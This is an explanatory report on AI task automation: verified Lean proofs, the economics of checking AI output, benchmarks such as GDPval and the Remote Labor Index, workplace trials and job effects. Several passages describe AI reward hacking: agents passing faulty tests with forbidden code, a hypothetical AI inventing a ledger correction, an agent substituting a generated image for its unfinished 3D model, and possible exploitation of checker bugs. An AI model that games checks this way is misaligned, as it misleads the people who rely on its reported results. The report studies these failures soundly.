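Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in almost 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results.

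Computers checked the steps, but people still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the intended one. Xena gives an example of how this can go wrong, using a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. A subtler mistake could produce a statement that can be proved but doesn't mean what its author intended.

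Checking a statement can itself take a lot of work. The definitions needed for a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, take up about 5,600 lines. Of roughly 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

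The checking software can have faults too. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to accept or reject proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in the kernel and other checkers, after AI became very good at finding them. Some people worried that AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner has never seen an agent try this without being asked. He responded by writing a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. This checker was among the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof.

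Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they could explain the proof in ordinary terms. By November 22, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide with the help of AI, but it reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other claims that the guide did not prove. A shortened Lean version of about 76,000 lines followed on November 25.

The Riemann proof is strong evidence that a reliable check that takes little effort can make AI's work usable even when nobody could read it all. It is weaker evidence for the benefits of training on scored answers, because we can't tell from a successful proof which part of a model's training made it possible. Mathematicians also had the rare advantage of having agreed on a precise statement of the goal long before AI reached it, whereas a marketing department, for example, can't define a successful campaign in a formal language like Lean.

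### Cost to automate and cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, separate the cost of having AI do a task from the cost of verifying the result. In their model, the cost to automate falls as computing power and available knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

c = w × t ÷ S

Here *w* is the verifier's wage, *t* is the feedback delay (how long it takes to learn whether the output was right) and *S* is the verifier's experience. The delay can be milliseconds for a programmer whose code fails to compile, or years for a venture capitalist waiting to see whether an investment was a good idea.

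Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 10. If errors show up within an hour, verification costs $10. If they take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, it costs $10,000. The formula includes the whole delay, not just the time the expert spends checking, because someone remains liable for an undetected error throughout. More experience reduces the cost, since an expert can often foresee how a decision will turn out.

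A firm automates a task if AI costs less than a worker, and can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than its budget for that task. These two conditions give four zones, each shown here with an illustrative example.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: matching payments to invoices | Runaway risk zone: choosing long-term investments |
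| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: calming a long family feud |

In this model, checkability mainly separates the AI uses that firms can afford to verify from the ones they can't. An easy check doesn't make AI able to do a task. Tasks in the runaway risk zone, where firms can't afford to verify the output, are still exposed, and firms may use AI for them without adequate checks.

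The earlier one-hour task shows why a firm might do this. An undetected error takes ten hours to fix, but suppose customers bear nine of those hours and the firm only one. Unchecked AI then takes less of the firm's time than checked AI at any success rate, and less than doing the work by hand if the AI is right more than about 3% of the time. Liability rules that make the firm pay for the full damage would give it a reason to check, or to keep a person on the task. Catalini and colleagues represent such rules as an increase in the firm's budget for verification.

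The cost of verification can also rise over time. In the model, people gain experience by doing or practicing measurable work, and each year they lose some of what they have learned. If AI does half of that work and nobody makes up for the lost practice, experience eventually falls by half, and the cost of verification doubles if wages stay the same. Hiring more experienced people may not lower this cost, because wages can rise faster with experience than checking speed does.

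Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checking another AI's work may share its blind spots, in which case checking would cost less but more errors would get through. When human experts do the checking, their corrections and code reviews become data that a company can use to train AI, so checking a task today can make it cheaper to automate later.

The formula for verification is crude. It makes the cost of checking proportional to the delay before the outcome is known, although an engineer can check the calculations for a bridge long before anyone knows whether it will stand for a century. It also accounts for the damage an error could do only through the budget. The four zones are still useful for thinking about tasks, but they come from a theoretical model and don't show how many real tasks belong in each.

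Catalini and colleagues also argue that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could verify the output in seconds. This is plausible, but people check chat responses and images more by quick judgment than by clear rules or tests.

### Briefs, forecasts and advice

Many exposed tasks have no clear right answer. In the version of their 2026 index fitted to Claude use, Mouchel and colleagues give the highest possible score to lawyers' task of preparing legal briefs and filing appeals. Environmental economists' task of developing models and forecasts scores 0.96 out of 1, though some of the forecasts may take decades to prove right or wrong. People already use Claude for both tasks. The rubric also counts outlining a negotiation strategy or planning a project as direct exposure. It requires equal quality but doesn't cover how the worker would confirm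 it.

Drafting is partly checkable. A lawyer can look up every case that a brief cites, but has to judge whether the argument will persuade the court. A bad draft is often worth repairing, but the break-even formula assumes that the person starts again by hand. Suppose a letter takes an hour to write by hand, or two minutes to generate with AI, 10 minutes to check and 15 minutes to repair. The total with AI is 27 minutes, which is less than half the time it takes by hand, so the task counts as exposed even if AI never gets the letter right on its own.

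Measures of exposure disagree about advice. Mouchel and colleagues score chiropractors' task of advising patients about treatment at zero, and one of their models labels a neuropsychologist's counseling of families as unexposed because it happens in person and in real time. But in Microsoft's study of Copilot conversations, advising was one of the most common things Copilot did. The difference seems to come mainly from whether someone has to be physically present, since the quality of advice is hard to measure in either setting. Frequent use doesn't show that Copilot's advice is good, because many people who ask for advice can't check it.

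The index in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* gives a broader comparison. Its scores for how easily AI could learn a task include verification along with seven other items, most of which are closely related to it. Across all tasks, the occupation scores have a correlation of 0.91 with the 2023 beta scores that GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues. Much of that agreement comes from physical work, which both indices rate low. Among computer-based tasks alone, the correlations are much lower:

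| 2023 exposure score | Correlation with how easily AI could learn the tasks |
|---|---|
| Alpha, rated by GPT-4 | 0.55 |
| Beta, rated by GPT-4 | 0.38 |
| Zeta, rated by GPT-4 | 0.01 |
| Beta, rated by people | −0.10 |

Tasks that GPT-4 rated as faster to do with a plain chatbot also tend to be easier to train AI on. The relationship disappears when tasks that need added software are counted as fully exposed, and it is slightly negative in the human ratings. Writers, editors and physicists are among the occupations with high exposure but low scores for ease of training. Language models produced most of these ratings, so the table is more reliable for showing how exposure and ease of training differ than for showing what AI can do.

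Some checkable work has little exposure to language models. A bricklayer can test a wall with a spirit level in seconds, but a language model can't lay the bricks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* lists power plant operators and railroad conductors, whose work often has verifiable outcomes but involves little text. Both occupations score low on the 2023 exposure measures but fairly high on how easily AI could learn their work.

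Checkable output is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for exposure. It is more defensible to say that, if AI can do a task reasonably well, the task is more exposed when checking and repairing the result takes much less time than doing the task by hand. A clear test can make checking fast, but for a short letter, reading it may be enough.

### Passing the test without doing the work

An easy check can also give false confidence. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that AI agents often passed a faulty programming test by writing code that the instructions forbade, especially after seeing another agent's cheating accepted. The experiments covered only programming problems, and one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

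The claim that a checkable output makes a task more exposed is weaker when the check is an automated test. The break-even formula uses the probability that a result is right, but a test measures only the probability that it passes. If AI finds ways to pass the test without doing the work, the task will look more exposed than it is. Training on the same test can make this worse by rewarding the errors it misses. A formal proof leaves much less room for this, provided people have confirmed that the statement says what was intended and the checker is sound.

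Bookkeeping work can pass a check and still be wrong. If the only test is whether the ledger and the bank statement agree, AI could pass it by inventing a correction for the missing amount. A bookkeeper would have to ask for the receipt to discover that the correction was made up.

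## Which tasks can AI finish end to end?

AI can finish many well-defined writing and office tasks from a single request, but it still fails at most larger projects. In a study of models released up to August 2025, experienced workers rated 60% of AI's written answers as usable without edits. In July 2026, the best AI agent completed 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The claim that AI can augment many tasks but automate few end to end is therefore about right for whole projects but too cautious for single documents.

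These studies are better evidence than exposure ratings because AI does the work and a person judges the result. But an average success rate doesn't show how many tasks a firm could automate. A rate of 60% could mean that AI always succeeds at 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest, or that it succeeds six times out of ten at each task. In the first case, a firm could find out which tasks AI always gets right and stop checking them, but in the second, someone would have to check every result.

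### Workers' ratings of AI answers

The largest of these studies, by Mertens and colleagues, is on task length. In March 2026, they described an ongoing collection of over 20,000 task examples, with answers from more than 40 models. In the July version, they analyze 12,078 of these examples, which cover 6,648 O*NET tasks, and more than 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 models.

GPT-4 first selected tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. Five models then answered each example of a task, and people with experience in the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. Answers rated 1 to 3 were not useful, those rated 4 to 6 were useful after editing, and those rated 7 or higher were usable as delivered. Mertens and colleagues treat a rating of 7 or higher as potential automation.

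| Quality required | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least good enough to use | 60% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% |

These figures are far above GPT-4's estimate that language models with added software could fully automate 1.86% of tasks, reported in the *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs*. The two are hard to compare because the GPT-4 estimate covers all O*NET tasks, including physical ones. The requests behind the higher figures also came with all the necessary information, which an office worker might have to spend a morning collecting.

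Success rates varied less between types of work than one might expect:

| Job family | Usable without edits | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Education and library | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
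| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

The study includes only tasks with a substantial written part, such as drafting a maintenance report, so the top row doesn't mean that AI can repair machines. The models did worse on computing tasks than on office support tasks, although code is easier to test than most office documents. This is weak evidence against the importance of checkable output, because the computing tasks were much longer and the models wrote a single answer without being able to run tests.

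The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose steadily from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace it would now be around 80%, though the data include no models from the past year. Mertens and colleagues project a success rate of 88 to 97% for most of these tasks by 2030, but describe this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

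Even the best models were not reliable enough to work alone for long, because they never reached an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person more than about five minutes.

### AI against professionals

OpenAI compared AI with people more directly in a set of tests called *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 mostly digital occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of them. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote for a client. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim.

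For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared AI's work with a person's without being told which was which. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and other models had recognizable habits. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score in the first results, from autumn 2025. Graders judged 47.6% of its work to be as good as the professional's or better. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%.

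Later scores are harder to compare. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without a GDPval result, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) noted. In another version of the test, GDPval-AA, an AI judge compares models with each other. Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 points on it, over 100 more than Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter item from mid-2026. On this kind of scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. GDPval-AA can't show how either model would do against a professional, because its comparisons include no human work.

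Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the cases in which GPT-5 lost, and the most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good as the person's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including 3% for catastrophic mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's work.

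Probably less than a fifth of GPT-5's work was therefore unfit for use, although the model lost about 60% of its comparisons. GDPval scores understate what AI can do for a firm that only needs acceptable work, but even the 3% may be too many for a firm that one catastrophic mistake could ruin.

### How much time review takes

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time AI would save if a professional reviewed each result and redid the unsatisfactory ones by hand. Each of the 220 tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing AI's work took 109. GPT-5 produced a result in about 4 minutes, which makes it 90 times as fast as a person if nobody checks its work.

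Most of that advantage disappears when a professional has to review the output. GPT-5 succeeded on 39% of the tasks, so the professional had to redo the other 61%, and the average time fell from 404 minutes to about 360. GPT-4o succeeded on 12.5%, and the average time rose to about 460 minutes.

At the 74% success rate of February 2026, the same calculation gives about 220 minutes, assuming the review takes as long as before and ties count as successes. That is close to the 50% saving that Eloundou and colleagues require to count a task as exposed. A success rate of 78% would meet that threshold.

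The real saving could be larger, since a professional would often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, and the calculation leaves out the time that firms already spend reviewing work by people. But it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

### What GDPval leaves out

Each GDPval request states exactly what the client or manager wants and includes the files needed. At work, people often have to gather this information themselves. The account manager might have to call the client to learn which equipment they need, or ask a colleague whether last year's discount still applies.

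Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this problem by shortening the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find certain data in the files and how to approach the task. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. The models still had all the files, so the experiment doesn't show how they would perform if they had to ask someone for the files.

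Each GDPval task also ends when the model delivers its work, so a client can't ask for a different layout or change their mind after seeing a draft. The tests leave out physical work, tasks that need a company's own software or personal data, and tasks that depend on talking to people or on knowledge that nobody has written down.

Brand and Burnham, who reviewed the tests for Epoch AI, found a smaller problem. About 5% of the public tasks ask for a forecast or analysis of a period that has since passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

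### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 complete projects that freelancers had already done, mostly for paying clients. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and computer games. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, and half cost $200 or less.

An AI agent receives the original brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

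When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mainly at cheaper ones. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of all AI submissions, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or empty files in 18%. In one incomplete submission, the video was 8 seconds long instead of 8 minutes.

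By July 2026, the best rate was more than six times as high. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results:

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% |

Some of the improvement may come from giving the agents a better setup. In the first tests, according to Brand and Burnham, agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. Claude Opus 4.5 already had the longer time limit and the additional software but scored only 3.75%, so those two changes were not enough by themselves.

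A higher rate doesn't necessarily make AI cheaper than a freelancer. Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average of $633. The actual cost was lower because the testers chose a limit that most projects would not reach. However, a client would also have to pay someone to find the one result in six that was good enough.

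### Why the results are so different

The type of work probably explains most of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects mostly involve images, sound, video or 3D models, which agents often have to make in graphical programs. In 2025, agents succeeded at some projects closer to their strengths, including report writing and code for interactive charts. They also did well at some audio work, such as separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment.

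Task length seems less important. Freelance projects take about four times as long as GDPval tasks, and GDPval scores fall as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the freelance projects doesn't fall with length. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they can't test a fast-moving computer game by playing it, which a professional can do quickly.

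The software may also have held the agents back. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers the agents used, so the agents had to work with less capable programs. A freelancer could choose the best tool for each project.

The different passing standards may matter too. A GDPval grader picks the better of two documents, so a report with an ugly table can still win on accuracy. But a client would probably reject an animation with one broken scene, even if the rest was excellent.

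Dealing with clients can't explain the gap, because neither test includes it. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, work in teams and any other project that requires talking to the client. So an agent that passed every project might still do badly at freelance work where the client changes the brief halfway through.

The freelance projects are also fairly quick to judge. Evaluators took 11 minutes on average, about a tenth of the time needed to review a GDPval result, partly because the researchers chose work that people could inspect on a screen. The projects still weren't easy for AI, perhaps because it's hard to write a program that detects flaws people can see, such as a childish-looking drawing.

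The Center for AI Safety tried to build an AI judge. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For one apartment design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was crude and unfinished. A judge would have had to open the 3D file to catch this.

### Scores from late 2026

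Newer tests give very different scores, partly because some of them use only hard tasks.

APEX-Agents consists of 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each takes a professional about two hours, and the agent has to find the right information in a folder full of unrelated files. The best score was 30% in February 2026 and 43.5% by mid-year, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. That is well below GDPval's 74%, although the APEX-Agents tasks are shorter. The unrelated files may be one reason, but the task writers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI.

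Another test, Agents' Last Exam, has programs compare the agent's work with hidden correct answers. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* gives the example of calculating legal fees from billing records under a jurisdiction's rules. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 59.3%. OpenAI didn't specify whether this was the test's pass rate or its score with partial credit, so the model may not have completed 59.3% of the tasks.

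| Test | Best score | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 74% | February 2026 | Brand and Burnham |
| APEX-Agents | 43.5% | Mid-2026 | Mercor |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | July 2026 | Center for AI Safety |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | September 2026 | OpenAI |

In November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* that the best AI score was only 12% on tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and materials science. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable and left out industries such as insurance and real estate. Their result shows that there is plenty of expert work AI can't yet do, but we can't infer much from it about ordinary office jobs.

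Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of the newest models on ordinary work. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two in the title, which lead its index of AI capabilities. In the same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised professional work that matches industry standards. Both could be right, since Epoch's tasks may be harder or less clearly specified than the documents OpenAI had in mind.

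AI agents still fail many long office tasks completely. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a July study of long tasks in office software, found that even the agent with the fewest complete failures scored zero on 38% of the tasks. People failed completely less often and had higher average scores. An employer can more easily plan around an assistant whose work is always slightly below standard than around one that sometimes delivers nothing.

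The older scores may already be too low. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% in September, compared with 67.5% for Claude Fable 5 on a slightly modified version. Fable 5 holds the record on the Remote Labor Index, which includes 3D design, so testing the newest agents on that index could well produce a higher automation rate.

### Trials of AI assistance at work

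Most of the evidence on augmentation comes from experiments that compare people working with and without AI. In a September 2025 review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60% in controlled experiments and 15 to 30% in field experiments, which take place on the job. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the gains in more complicated work are less certain.

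*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is a field study of live customer-support chat, a kind of task for which the three properties are poor predictors. It covered 5,172 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents got slightly faster but the quality of their work fell a little.

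*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomized trials covering 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

METR found the opposite in a smaller trial in early 2025. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers working on large software projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to make them faster. In February 2026, METR said that newer tools probably sped developers up, but it could no longer measure this reliably because many developers didn't want to work without AI.

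Together, the programming trials suggest that AI can help less when a person already knows the work very well. They also show that people can misjudge whether AI is saving them time, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask workers to estimate those savings.

Some apparent augmentation may be automation. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that inexperienced people in experiments sometimes submitted AI's answer unchanged. The results then show these people working faster, although AI did the whole task.

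In *Global Automation Atlas*, which used a language model to rate tasks, more tasks were suited only to replacing labor than only to augmenting it in all 124 economies. About half of the exposed tasks were suited to both. These results differ from the claim that far more tasks are open to augmentation than to automation. But they don't contradict the trials, because the ratings cover robots and ordinary software as well as AI, and a task can count as replacing labor even if a person still does part of it.

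### Sorting tasks by how far AI gets

The trials suggest four rough groups of tasks. None of the researchers rated their tasks on the three properties, so all the information about those properties in the table is inferred.

| Group | Examples | Explicit steps | Human-directed sub-tasks | Checkable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished alone | Coding a simple interactive chart, separating vocals from music | Usually | Not needed after the request | Code by testing it, audio by ear |
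| Finished after human review | Price quotes, research reports, spreadsheets | Mostly | Possible but often unnecessary | Facts and figures, but not presentation |
| Sped up only in part | Live customer support, work on a large software project | For some parts | Yes | Code, but not a customer's satisfaction |
| Barely touched | Laying bricks, washing a patient | Often | Only for planning and paperwork | Often |

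The examples of work that AI finished alone come from projects it completed to a client's standard in 2025. They show that AI can do such work, but not that it succeeds every time. A firm could safely skip checking the work only if mistakes were rare or did little harm. For now, that probably limits the tasks AI can finish end to end to short, low-stakes ones and those a program can test, such as the computer-checked proofs discussed earlier.

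Most GDPval tasks belong in the second group. AI often produces a complete document, but a professional has to read it to check whether it is good. Before AI starts, a person has also decided what the document is for and collected the files. If AI had to do that too, some of these tasks would move to the third group. This is an inference from the experiment with shortened requests, which found worse results but didn't measure how much human help would fix them.

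The evidence for the third group comes from trials in which people kept control of the work, so it can't show whether AI could have done more alone. Harder customer conversations, such as calming an upset client, probably remain in this group even where a bot answers the simple questions. Many of the failed freelance projects may also belong here, but the Remote Labor Index doesn't measure whether, for example, a designer would save hours by starting from AI's floor plan or would find it quicker to draw a new one.

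The last group is the least certain because the trials excluded physical work. Bricklaying has clear steps and an easily checked result, so the three properties would wrongly place it near the top of the table. A language model can help a bricklayer only with paperwork such as estimates and invoices.

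## What does task exposure say about jobs?

Even a complete list of the tasks AI can finish alone would not show whether employers will want more or fewer workers in an occupation, or what they will pay. So far, US employment of young workers has fallen behind in exposed jobs, but unemployment among exposed workers has not clearly risen.

An average exposure score treats a job's tasks as separate items that a firm can remove one by one. This is misleading if some tasks are hard to separate, if doing one task well makes the others more valuable, if the tasks that disappear need much more or less expertise than the rest, or if the job has only a few tasks.

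### Tasks that are costly to separate

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can help a worker with one task or do it alone, leaving the other to a person. In a weak bundle, the tasks are easy to split, so AI takes one over and the job shrinks to the other. Workers then lose out if lower prices don't bring in many more customers. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work, but one person still has to do both tasks and keeps more of the revenue.

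In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives the example of travel agents. Websites could easily take over searching for flights and issuing tickets, and US employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The agents who stayed moved upmarket and began charging planning fees. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

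Tasks are easier to separate in some accounting jobs than in others. In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation, but the US now has 1.6 million of them. The government expects that number to grow by 5% by 2034, and the number of bookkeeping clerks to fall by 6%. According to Garicano, the difference arises because a firm can easily separate reconciling ledgers from other work, whereas an accountant who interprets tax law for a client also signs the audit and carries the legal risk.

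He lists three things that hold a bundle together:

- Nobody can predict which tasks a customer will need. A routine call about a bug may reveal a serious problem with the account, and switching between AI and a person is costly.
- Doing one task helps with another. A radiologist who has spoken with the patient reads the scan better.
- The tasks produce a joint result, so it is hard to tell which one caused a failure, and somebody has to answer for the whole.

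Human-directed sub-tasks are close to the reverse of a strong bundle, because a worker can separate them from the rest of the task.

The theory is hard to use for forecasting because, as Garicano acknowledged in a July talk, good research on which bundles will survive is still lacking (Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026). A bundle can also weaken if coordinating people and AI becomes easier. Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that even a strong bundle can preserve a senior job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. For example, a law firm might keep its partners but stop hiring people to review documents.

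### When the quality of tasks multiplies

In some jobs, one badly done task spoils the whole result. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models such jobs by multiplying the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them. The title refers to the O-ring, the type of seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the algebra. A worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it. If the worker divides the time evenly, output is

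(ah ÷ n)ⁿ

Now a machine takes over *k* of the tasks and does each with quality θ. The worker spreads the same hours over the rest, so output becomes

θᵏ × (ah ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, and *a* is 1. The worker spends two hours on each task, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine does one task as well as the worker did, the worker can spend about 2.67 hours on each of the other three, and output rises to about 38. If the machine is only half as good, output still rises to about 19.

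In the model, the worker becomes more than twice as productive by concentrating on the remaining tasks. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents, for example, can spend more time on strategy. An index that gives each task equal weight would score this job as 25% exposed, which could be read as a quarter less work for people. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that average exposure across tasks overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other in this way. Automating one task also changes the gain from automating the next, so firms may automate several at once after a long period of little change, much as with AI chains.

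The size of the effect depends on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. That may be roughly true of legal strategy for a while, but a second hour spent proofreading a one-page letter adds almost nothing. Higher productivity also doesn't guarantee more jobs. Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten, but customers still buy only ten a day, the firm needs one worker.

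### Expert tasks and simple tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two clerical occupations that lost many routine tasks to computers.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

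Computers took over the simpler part of an accounting clerk's job, such as basic bookkeeping, and left problems that need specialized knowledge. Fewer people were qualified for the remaining work, and those who were could earn more. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing. More people could do the job, so employment grew and wages fell.

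Autor and Thompson tested this explanation on 303 US occupations. They compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared or been added. They treated a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a field. Occupations that lost simple tasks tended to have rising wages and falling employment, and those that lost expert tasks tended to have the opposite.

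They acknowledge another possible reason for the decline in accounting clerks: customers may not have wanted much more bookkeeping as it became cheaper. They rule this out in their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to price. Still, the two occupations would have had similar exposure scores in 1980, although accounting clerks were about to decline in number and the other occupation was about to almost triple in size.

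### The last task left

Automating the last task in a job saves a firm much more than automating one of many. Imas gives the example of a $10 million system that takes over a single task. The firm has to keep paying the worker if 19 other tasks remain, but saves the whole wage if that task was the only one left.

Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although language-model indices rate consultants far more exposed. A long-haul driver's main task is to move the truck safely from one place to another, and companies already run driverless trucks commercially on limited routes. A consultant has at least seven or eight interdependent tasks, including research, presentations and dealing with clients.

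Each automated task may make the worker more valuable, as the argument about multiplying quality suggests, but it also leaves the firm with fewer tasks to automate before it can save the whole salary.

The number of tasks in an occupation is hard to measure because it depends on who writes the list. O*NET, for example, may list parts of the same activity as separate tasks. The relevant number is how many tasks would each require the firm to keep a person if it automated everything else.

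### Firms that adopted AI before ChatGPT

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested whether it matters how exposure is spread within a job. They used résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023 to identify what each firm used AI for, then measured how similar those uses were to O*NET's task descriptions. Exposure scores for the same occupation therefore differed between firms.

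Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in many ways, so the researchers also used data on where each firm had recruited in the past. If a bank usually hires from a university that starts producing more AI graduates, adopting AI becomes cheaper for that bank for reasons largely unrelated to its own prospects.

An increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's average exposure reduced its share of a firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. But an increase of one standard deviation in how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5%. The second result fits the idea that workers gain by focusing on the tasks that remain. Software that files expense reports, for example, takes over one chore and frees time for the rest of the job, while a customer service chatbot may affect most of a representative's tasks.

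AI also helped adopting firms grow. Within firms, employment in well-paid, highly exposed occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed. When Hampole and colleagues accounted for the growth of adopting firms, these occupations' share of total employment rose slightly. Food preparation workers lost share despite little exposure, because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

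The data on AI adoption end in 2023, so these results mostly concern older forms of AI. The same mechanisms may apply to language models, but the percentages could be quite different.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence on employment since ChatGPT's release comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (November 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. They used the 2023 ratings and adjusted for changes at each firm, so a firm that cut all its hiring equally would not affect the estimate. More experienced workers had no significant decline.

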